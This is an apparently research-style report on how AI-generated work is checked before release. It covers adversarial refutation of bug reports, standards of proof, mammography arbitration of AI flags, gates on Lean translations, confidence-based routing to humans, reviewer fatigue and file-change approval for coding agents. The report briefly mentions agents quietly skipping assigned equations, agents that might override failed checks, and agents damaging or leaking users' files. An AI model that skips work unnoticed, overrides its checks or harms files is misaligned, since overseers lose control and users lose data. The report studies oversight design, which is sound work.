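An ablation reran PaperJury on six of the 12 papers, both with the trial and with a single model judgment in its place. Without the trial, agreement with the experts fell from 0.881 to 0.728, while F1 for finding problems stayed almost the same (0.649 and 0.642), as expected if the trial affects only how problems are handled after they are found. The fall in agreement is large, but it comes from six papers and has no error margin. The ablation removed the defense, the jury and the vote together, so it can't show whether hearing a defense matters or whether several votes would have been enough.

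### Trying to refute every report

Software maintainers have good reason to filter out false reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the curl project ended its bug bounty program after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Agarwal, working alone over 31 days, used language models to look for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, and tried to refute each finding before reporting it.

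In the final version of the procedure, one agent argues that a suspected security flaw is real, while two others try to disprove it. Those two see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't sway them. A larger group, only some of whom have seen the earlier arguments, then reviews the claims that survive. The next step is a practical test, such as running the program on an input that should trigger the flaw. Finally, a model from another company criticizes the remaining claims.

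The procedure removed about 135 of roughly 171 candidates (79%). The first stage removed about 63% of the candidates and the second about 42% of the rest, which together account for nearly all the removals. The later stages may still be needed, because the few false reports that reach them have already fooled all the earlier reviewers. Agarwal ran no ablation, assigned the removals to stages afterwards and changed the procedure during the campaign, so the gain can't be credited to any one stage. It can't be credited to the procedure as a whole either, since some targets had more bugs to find. PaperJury's ablation is small, but it does isolate the effect of its trial.

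The 79% is also a poor measure of accuracy, because some of the discarded candidates may have been real defects, and Agarwal did not measure how many. Outside experts accepted many of the candidates that passed the filter, which is good evidence that it lets real defects through.

Reviewers can be unanimous and still be wrong. In an early campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ten agents checked a supposed flaw and all confirmed it. The flaw would have let an attacker learn about a secret key from how the software responded to altered messages. But when another agent compiled the library and ran three test cases, the two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker could learn nothing from the responses. The reviewers had all assumed that any correctly formatted message would yield the real key, but only the original message does.

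Agents unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a color management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for other ways to trigger it, produced a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked. The flaw received an official vulnerability number.

Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. That goes too far, because failures are easy to notice and nobody counted how often unanimous agents were right. But the cases do show a weakness of examining only disputes, since nobody would have checked either one. A test can be useful without a dispute, but it can also fail. In another campaign, a test designed to detect a leak in a library detected its own calculation instead.

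### How much proof to demand

An adjudicator who is told to reject every doubtful report will confirm fewer errors than one who is told to keep anything worth correcting. This choice is the standard of proof, and it should depend on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that a reported error is real, *A* the cost of acting on a false report and *M* the cost of ignoring a real error. Accepting the report is better when

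*q* > *A*/(*A* + *M*)

If ignoring an error in a patient's recorded drug allergies is nine times as harmful as checking them needlessly, a doctor should look into any report of an error that has more than a 10% chance of being right. The threshold is 90% for a bug report if a false one does nine times as much harm to a volunteer maintainer as a delayed fix does to users.

Fox and colleagues measured how much the standard changes the results. They gave a model a strict instruction to refute a candidate if doing so was at all defensible, and a lenient instruction to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts were the same for both instructions. The table covers 1,295 candidates from 115 notes.

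| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A vendor and a critic could truthfully report very different results for the same notes, from about a quarter having an error to nearly all. The instruction affected the result far more than the tiebreak did, though the choice of model also doubled the share of notes with an error. The standard also affects comparisons between products. The share of candidates confirmed was 4.5 times as high for one product as for another under the strict standard, but the ratio fell to 1.2 under the lenient one, and two of the products swapped ranks.

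When text appeared under the wrong heading, the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of the sampled candidates and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. There is no single true rate between them, because whether a misplaced sentence counts as an error depends on what the notes are for, and someone has to decide that before errors can be counted.

Two clinicians judged some of the results without knowing the panel's verdicts. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also reviewed a combined 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. The panel had rejected 1,697 candidates of that kind, almost three times as many as it confirmed overall. This suggests that the strict count leaves out many real errors. However, the clinicians judged 45 of the 46 items they saw genuine, so they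 may tend to accept whatever an examiner has flagged.

The strict panel upheld only 6.1% of 1,284 candidate omissions, compared with 32.2% of wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of invented content. A skeptic can settle a dispute about a dose by finding the number in the transcript. For an omission, the skeptic also has to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note, and can nearly always defend leaving it out. GPT-5.5 reread 40 rejected omissions and attributed most of the rejections to judgments about importance or scope. In ten cases, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. GPT-5.5 judged that three had been wrongly rejected, but it had helped to reject these candidates in the first place.

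Earlier audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up 54 to 86% of scribes' errors, compared with 23.1% in the study by Fox and colleagues. They suggest that differences in how researchers count errors could explain the gap. The strictness of the instruction explains little of it, because omissions were still only 28.2% of the errors confirmed under the lenient instruction in their experiment. The candidate errors they started with, or the scribe products, probably matter more.

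An extra stage of review can also unintentionally shift the standard. In *AstroReview*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-2.5-72B, now an old model, judge proposals for observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope. The good examples were 13,411 abstracts of accepted proposals. Because rejected proposals are confidential, the researchers made weak examples by deleting and shuffling sentences in the accepted abstracts and replacing exact details with vague ones.

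| Configuration | Right on good proposals | Right on weak proposals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8% | 58.5% | 69.1% |
| Two reviewers and a meta-review | 80.5% | 48.2% | 64.3% |
| The same, with a reliability check | 87.1% | 46.7% | 66.9% |

The last configuration has a meta-reviewer that combines the two reviews and a final check that corrects unsupported or inconsistent comments. Its accuracy on good proposals was 87%, which the paper's abstract highlights, but it also accepted more than half of the weak ones, and on average it was right less often than a single reviewer. The extra stages made the system more lenient but no better at telling good proposals from weak ones. The statistic *d*′ measures that ability separately from the general tendency to accept proposals, and under its usual assumptions it is 1.05 for both the single reviewer and the full configuration.

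The AstroReview team points out that the weak proposals still described science that had once won telescope time, so a reviewer had some reason to accept them. That may explain why accuracy on them was low throughout, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell by almost 12 points when the system judged the same abstracts with more stages.

### When arbitrators overrule a correct flag

Breast screening provides much larger samples, and follow-up eventually shows which women had cancer. In Britain, two specialists read each mammogram. If they disagree, arbitrators decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI in a retrospective study of 45,602 women at two London centers. Pairs drawn from 22 specialists arbitrated, and they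 could see the AI's marks and the first reader's decision. One center sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every proposed recall.

The arbitrators overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases (74%) where it had flagged a woman without cancer for recall. They also overruled 93 correct flags, about one for every 25 incorrect flags they overruled. The study does not give the rate for correct flags, but the shares of cancers that the AI marked imply that it flagged about 440 of the 723 cancers, so arbitration overturned roughly a fifth of its correct flags.

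Most of these losses were cancers that the original screening had missed and that appeared within about three years. The AI flagged about 105 cancers of this kind, and the arbitrators dismissed 80. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together had flagged 65.4% of all the cancers, compared with 55.7% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%. Arbitration removed almost all of the AI's potential to find cancers earlier, but pairing the AI with one reader still worked about as well as using two readers and cut the estimated reading time by 40%.

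The arbitrators had some reason to overrule the AI, even for women who did have cancer. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked entirely the wrong place. It also gave no explanation or confidence score, and it could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, as the arbitrators often could. An adjudicator who sees only a box on an image has little reason to change their mind if they see nothing there.

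*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on radiologists in Germany who used AI during ordinary screening. A consensus group reviewed 8,032 examinations although the AI had called them normal. The group recalled 1,905 of those women, and 20 had cancer. The AI also prompted radiologists to reconsider 2,233 examinations. They accepted 1,077 of the prompts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The AI's "normal" verdicts were nearly always right in these disputed cases, but always accepting them would have missed the 20 cancers. Its prompts were much less reliable, since only about a fifth of the accepted ones led to a cancer diagnosis.

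Replacing the arbitrator with the AI has a similar drawback. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied a model to women whom human readers had recalled between 2011 and 2013. The model would have prevented 30.1% of the false recalls, but it would also have lowered the share of malignant lesions detected from 96.7% to 91.1%.

Mammography is well suited to adjudication because everyone looks at the same images and answers one question. In a long report, a disputed sentence may be partly right, and the adjudicator may also have to choose a correction. An adjudicator could remove the supply-chain explanation from the Boeing report and still leave in the wrong figure of $71.2 billion, if neither accountant had questioned it.

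## Blocking, releasing and routing work after review

Jarmak distinguishes advice from an effective gate by what can happen after a rejection. Work rejected in an advisory review can still go ahead, whereas a gate connects the verdict to the release step, so a rejection stops or changes that step. Suppose two accountants agree that nothing in Boeing's filing supports the supply-chain explanation in a draft report, and one of them says so in a comment. If the system emails the report to clients at six o'clock regardless of the comments, the review was only advisory.

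People under a deadline can easily ignore advice, which is a good reason to use gates. But a gate also enforces the check's mistakes. The completion gates for coding agents could only send an agent back to its task, but a gate before release can keep a correct report from its readers.

### Errors released and correct work withheld

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, measured this trade-off on mathematical statements that agents had translated into Lean, the proof-checking language that KAPPA also uses. Their gate withholds a statement if it fails any of several checks. One model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates it back into English without seeing the original, and a judge compares the two English versions. Where possible, a program computes both sides of an equation at sample points, and another program looks for vacuously true statements.

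They tested the gate on 471 statements, 182 correct and 289 wrong, and compared it with single models judging alone. The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 statements, 100 of them wrong.

| Gate | Correct, released | Correct, withheld | Wrong, released | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 791 | 109 | 25 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 742 | 158 | 10 | 90 |
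| Combined checks | 495 | 405 | 2 | 98 |

As review stops more errors, it withholds more correct statements for each additional error stopped. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 stops 15 more wrong statements and withholds 49 more correct ones, about three for each error. Moving from GPT-5.5 to the combined checks stops 8 more errors and withholds 247 more correct statements, about 31 for each error. That second step is worthwhile only if releasing a wrong statement does at least 31 times as much harm as withholding a correct one.

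The number of correct statements withheld for each error stopped depends heavily on how much of the work is wrong to begin with. In the test, 61% of the statements were wrong, and the combined checks withheld only about two more correct statements than GPT-5.5 for each further error they stopped. Mei and Douglas report that 4.8% of the statements their gate released were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5. In the batch of 1,000, the same two gates would have error rates of about 0.3% and 1.3%. A team therefore can't expect a published error rate for released work to hold for its own work.

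The test set also included errors that the researchers made on purpose, so natural errors may be easier or harder to stop. On a separate set of graduate-level problems, the gate flagged 38.4% of the statements labeled correct, but expert review found real defects in roughly two thirds of the flagged statements. Most of these defects were mistakes in the original problem that the translation faithfully copied. Whether a gate should stop a faithful translation of a false theorem depends on what people will use the translation for.

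Withheld work isn't necessarily lost. In this project an agent repairs the easy cases and people look at the hard ones, so the main harm of a false alarm is the time it takes to clear. Mei and Douglas consider the false alarms acceptable for that reason. Their argument depends on how quickly someone can clear them, because 405 correct statements are withheld in every batch of 1,000.

### A gate at every stage

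Mei and Douglas use their checks to build a Lean version of a standard reference work on mathematical functions. They build it in three stages, with a gate after each.

| Stage | What the agents do | What the gate requires for each equation |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Write the equation as a Lean statement | A statement, or a recorded reason for leaving it out |
| Verify | Run the checks and fix simple mistakes | A "verified" stamp, or an entry in a file for human review |
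| Prove | Write the proof | A complete proof that Lean accepts, or an entry in a list of unproved statements |

The alternative in each row stops an agent from quietly skipping an equation, which Mei and Douglas name as one of the main risks of letting agents work alone. An auditing agent then reviews the recorded failures, corrects the simple ones and suggests solutions for the rest. Its corrections must go through the checks again. Only a human expert may stamp a statement that has failed the checks, for instance when the Lean version is right and the check failed because of a misprint in the reference work.

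This rule leaves the final decision to an expert outside the automated process and still lets the project correct a wrong verdict. If an agent could override a failed check, the misunderstanding that led to a wrong statement could also lead the agent to release it. The expert can make mistakes too, but overrides are supposed to be rare, so the expert can give each one more attention than a reviewer who approves every statement could.

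The gates restrict stamping more than they restrict further work on an equation. At the time of the paper, the library contained 1,326 equations, of which 641 had a stamp and 1,142 had a complete proof, so at least 501 had a proof but no stamp. A proof can't replace the stamp, because Lean also accepts correct proofs of mistranslated statements. The verification stage doesn't prevent another program from importing an unstamped theorem if that program doesn't check for the stamp.

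Some errors can be detected only late in the process. One Lean statement described an infinite list of a function's zeros, ordered by the wrong quantity. That ordering contradicted the statement's other assumptions, and any conclusion can be proved from contradictory assumptions. The models judged the translation faithful, and Lean accepted the proof. To detect such cases, a program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. This check needs a finished proof, so it can run only at the end, where failing it removes the stamp. Mei and Douglas wrote the check because of this case, so the case shows why a late check is useful but doesn't test how well this one works.

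### Blocking a value or passing on the doubt

A system can block everything a verifier disputes, or it can pass the dispute to an adjudicator. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared these two uses of the same verifier. The EviSearch system fills in a 133-cell table for each published clinical trial of treatments for a form of prostate cancer. One agent reads the whole paper and another searches its text. A third extracts the values itself before seeing the other two agents' answers, then chooses among all three.

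The verifier gets a proposed value and the page it supposedly comes from. It must work out its own answer from that page before comparing the two. This guards against confirming a number merely because it appears on the page, since it may be the answer to a different question.

One version of the system kept any value that the verifier could not reproduce out of the table. In the other, the verifier's reading went to the adjudicating agent, which could still keep the value. The system then marked the value and sent it to a person. Ahuja and colleagues report the effects as percentages of all cells, and this report's table gives them as counts per 10,000 cells.

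| Effect of the verifier's disagreement | It blocks the value | It informs the adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Values dropped | 210 | 110 |
| Share of dropped values that were correct | 53% | 50% |
| Cells corrected | 26 | 38 |
| Cells spoiled | 34 | 34 |

On balance, blocking left 8 fewer cells correct out of every 10,000, and informing left 4 more correct. Both effects are tiny, and the difference between them is about one cell in every six papers. The figures pool two runs and are given without a margin of error. Ahuja and colleagues write that the informed adjudicator corrected twice as many cells, but the counts are 38 and 26, a ratio of about 1.5.

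The 53% is more useful for deciding what to do with a disagreement. It means that a value the verifier disputed and the system then dropped was about as likely to be right as wrong. The verifier is given only the cited page, and when it finds nothing there, it can't tell a missing value from one it has overlooked.

Blocking could still be better for some uses. About 47% of the dropped values were wrong. If a wrong survival figure in a treatment guideline does clearly more harm than a blank, that error rate justifies leaving the cell empty. The accuracy score does not account for this difference in harm. Where a person is available, marking the value and asking them is better than blocking or releasing it, as long as there are few enough marked values for them to read the page each time.

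### Choosing what people see

Routing means deciding which items go to human review and which go out without it. EviSearch sends a cell to a person when its two extraction agents give different values for it or the verifier can't reproduce the value. The agents read the paper in different ways, so their mistakes overlap less than those of two identical agents would.

The 15.6% of cells sent to review contained 40% of the errors, about two and a half times as many as a random selection of the same size would contain. If the reviewer corrects every error in these cells, accuracy rises from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells would raise it to 93.0%.

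Those figures assume a perfect reviewer, and no person took part. If reviewers fixed only a third of the errors, the share of faulty drafts that physicians repaired in the patient-message simulation, accuracy would be about 92.9%. The search agent alone scored 92.3% with no adjudicator or review. Reviewers of these cells might well do better than the physicians because they see the competing values and the highlighted passage, but the benefit of routing depends on whether they do.

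Disagreement can't reveal a value that both agents missed. If people also checked every cell that both agents left empty, accuracy would rise to 98.0%, again assuming a perfect reviewer, but they would have to check 63.4% of the table. The extra checks would find about a quarter as many errors per cell as the first ones.

When there is only one agent, a simple alternative is to ask how confident it is. Jain and colleagues combined people and a model in this way for fact-checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to how companies decide, before deploying an agent, how much human review it needs to reach a required level of reliability. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI.

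Let *s* be the share of cases that the system releases without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that are right once a person has finished with them. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*h*

A higher confidence threshold sends more cases to people, which helps if they decide those cases correctly more often than the agent would have.

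Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within two days of a scan. They chose a threshold for each agent using half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. An agent qualified only if the results from the second half gave 95% confidence that the arrangement was right at least 76% of the time.

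GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. The chance that a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best of the 16 agents reached only 0.71, so all the signals are fairly weak.

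The comparison of review shares is less reliable because agents tend to state the same few confidence levels, so a threshold can only move in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9% because Qwen's next available threshold far overshot the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

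The largest uncertainty is *h*, the share of reviewed cases that end up right. No clinician reviewed the cases, and the calculations assume a value of 90%, which puts Sonnet 5's result at roughly 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 0.86. But the cases it routes to people are its hardest. If its overall accuracy was about the same on this half of the cases as on the other, it got slightly less than half of the routed ones right. To reach 90%, clinicians would have to fix about four in five of its errors without changing any correct verdicts. If they fixed a third, *h* would be about 0.64.

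Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the lowest *h* at which each agent would still qualify with its threshold unchanged. For Sonnet 5 it is 0.68, so the agent would not qualify if clinicians fixed only a third of its errors. Of the 15 agents that qualified, 12 would still qualify at an *h* of 0.80, but only 5 at 0.75. Reporting this minimum is helpful when a result depends on an untested reviewer, because a hospital can compare it with the measured performance of its own clinicians.

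Human performance also limits how accurate the arrangement can be. At every threshold in the study, fewer than 90% of the released verdicts were right, so no mix of released and reviewed cases could be right more than 90% of the time. An organization that needed 95% accuracy would have to improve the reviewers or the agent rather than adjust the threshold.

### Where a review does the most good

Confidence routing sends people the items most likely to be wrong. But finding an error helps less if the reviewer can't do anything about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking items by the expected benefit of reviewing them:

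benefit = (probability of error × chance of repair × harm) / cost of the review

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer would have only a 10% chance of fixing the error. Another has a 50% chance of containing a wrong number, which anyone can look up and a reviewer would correct 90% of the time. If the errors are equally harmful and the reviews cost the same, the second answer is the better one to review, because review has a 45% chance of fixing an error there and only a 9% chance in the first.

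The experiment used 720 answers based on financial reports and scientific abstracts. Half contained a planted error of one of five kinds, such as a changed number, a reversed direction or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Only 144 of the answers could be reviewed. Both rankings used the same estimate of how likely each answer was to be wrong, but the second also factored in the probable type of error, using weights the researchers set by hand.

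| Measured after 144 reviews | Ranked by risk | Ranked by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers remaining after repairs | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Unreviewed errors, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The first row shows almost no gain because little was possible. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% of the errors must go unreviewed, and the ranking by risk was already close to that minimum. The gain is in the second row, because the ranking by benefit selected about 102 repairable errors, compared with about 43 for the ranking by risk.

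The result in the third row got worse because ranking by benefit filled the queue with changed numbers, which are easy to repair but which the researchers had rated least severe. In one run, the ranking selected 93% of the changed numbers but none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applies, which the researchers had rated twice as severe.

The gain in repairs also comes partly from the design of the test. No one repaired the errors, and a fixed rule decided which ones counted as repairable. The rule excluded every overstated scope and every unsupported conclusion, which together made up half of the errors. A ranking that favors repairable types of error was bound to do well under that rule if it could recognize the types. When Park and colleagues raised the two ratings behind each repair weight by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (88.8% of errors remained, compared with 88.1%).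 When they changed the ratings randomly, the advantage remained in every trial with changes of up to 0.1 and in 84% of trials with changes of up to 0.3.

The rule also does not count the benefit of withholding an answer. A reviewer who sees that a conclusion goes too far can block it without knowing how to rewrite it. The chance of repair should therefore count heavily in valuing a review by an editor who can only correct the text. When the reviewer can block the text, the probability of error and the harm matter more, so the severity-weighted row is the better measure.

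The benefit formula leaves out the damage false alarms can do to work that is nearly always right, so some items should go out unreviewed even when a reviewer is free.

### Sending more work to a tired reviewer

The discussion so far has assumed that each review has the same chance of success, however many came before it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption in a computer model of a person who approves a coding agent's actions. Turan simulated the reviewer rather than running an experiment with people, and assumed how the reviewer tires.

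Turan collected 125 possible actions, such as deleting a folder or installing a package, and judged that 83 of them needed approval or should never run. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65.

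| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, less danger gets through when the reviewer sees about two thirds of the actions rather than all of them. The guard lets some dangerous actions run that a fresh reviewer would have stopped, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the rest. Without fatigue, sending nearly everything to the reviewer had worked better on the same data, because Turan weighted releasing the worst actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

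The result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan says. People might tire more slowly, recover after a break or become more alert once they catch something. The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues observed fits the model but doesn't confirm it. The 64% and 72% figures therefore can't guide the choice of a real threshold. Dangerous actions were also unusually common in this set, making up two thirds of the total.

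The order of reviews also matters. In this model, an extra review makes the reviewer worse only at the reviews that come after it, so if the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, adding safer-looking ones at the end would never let more danger through. Someone with a stack of finished reports can choose that order, but a person supervising an agent usually can't, because the agent needs an answer before it takes its next step.

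### Approval prompts in coding tools

Many coding tools ask for permission this way, one action at a time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default settings of six of them. When an agent used the tool's own editing functions to change a file in the current project, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked first, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor did not.

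Frequent prompts delay the agent and cause approval fatigue. Zhong and colleagues write that users often end up approving everything blindly or switching to a mode without prompts, sometimes called YOLO mode. When users approve blindly, the agent still has to wait for an answer, but the answer no longer depends on what the agent proposes to do.

A prompt also comes too early. The user sees a command before it runs and has to guess which files it will change. This is like asking an accountant to approve a report's section on costs before it has been written.

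Zhong and colleagues therefore moved most of the approval to a later point. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the real files as they were until the user has reviewed the actual changes and accepted them. This is still a gate, but the agent can work without stopping for approval at every step. It can also see what each command did and return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

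On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with the usual prompts, and needed fewer responses from the user. On 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden harmful side effect, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, the agents mistook the harmful change for part of the task and left it among the changes waiting for approval. The user can then prevent the harm only by noticing the change in the final review.

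For file changes, this arrangement probably uses a person's attention better than a long series of prompts, since it requires fewer decisions and provides more evidence for each. It also addresses a real problem. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and in 40% of those with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

Holding back changes doesn't help with actions that take effect immediately. Once an agent has sent a password to someone else, rejecting its file changes won't make the password secret again. YoloFS therefore still prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files.
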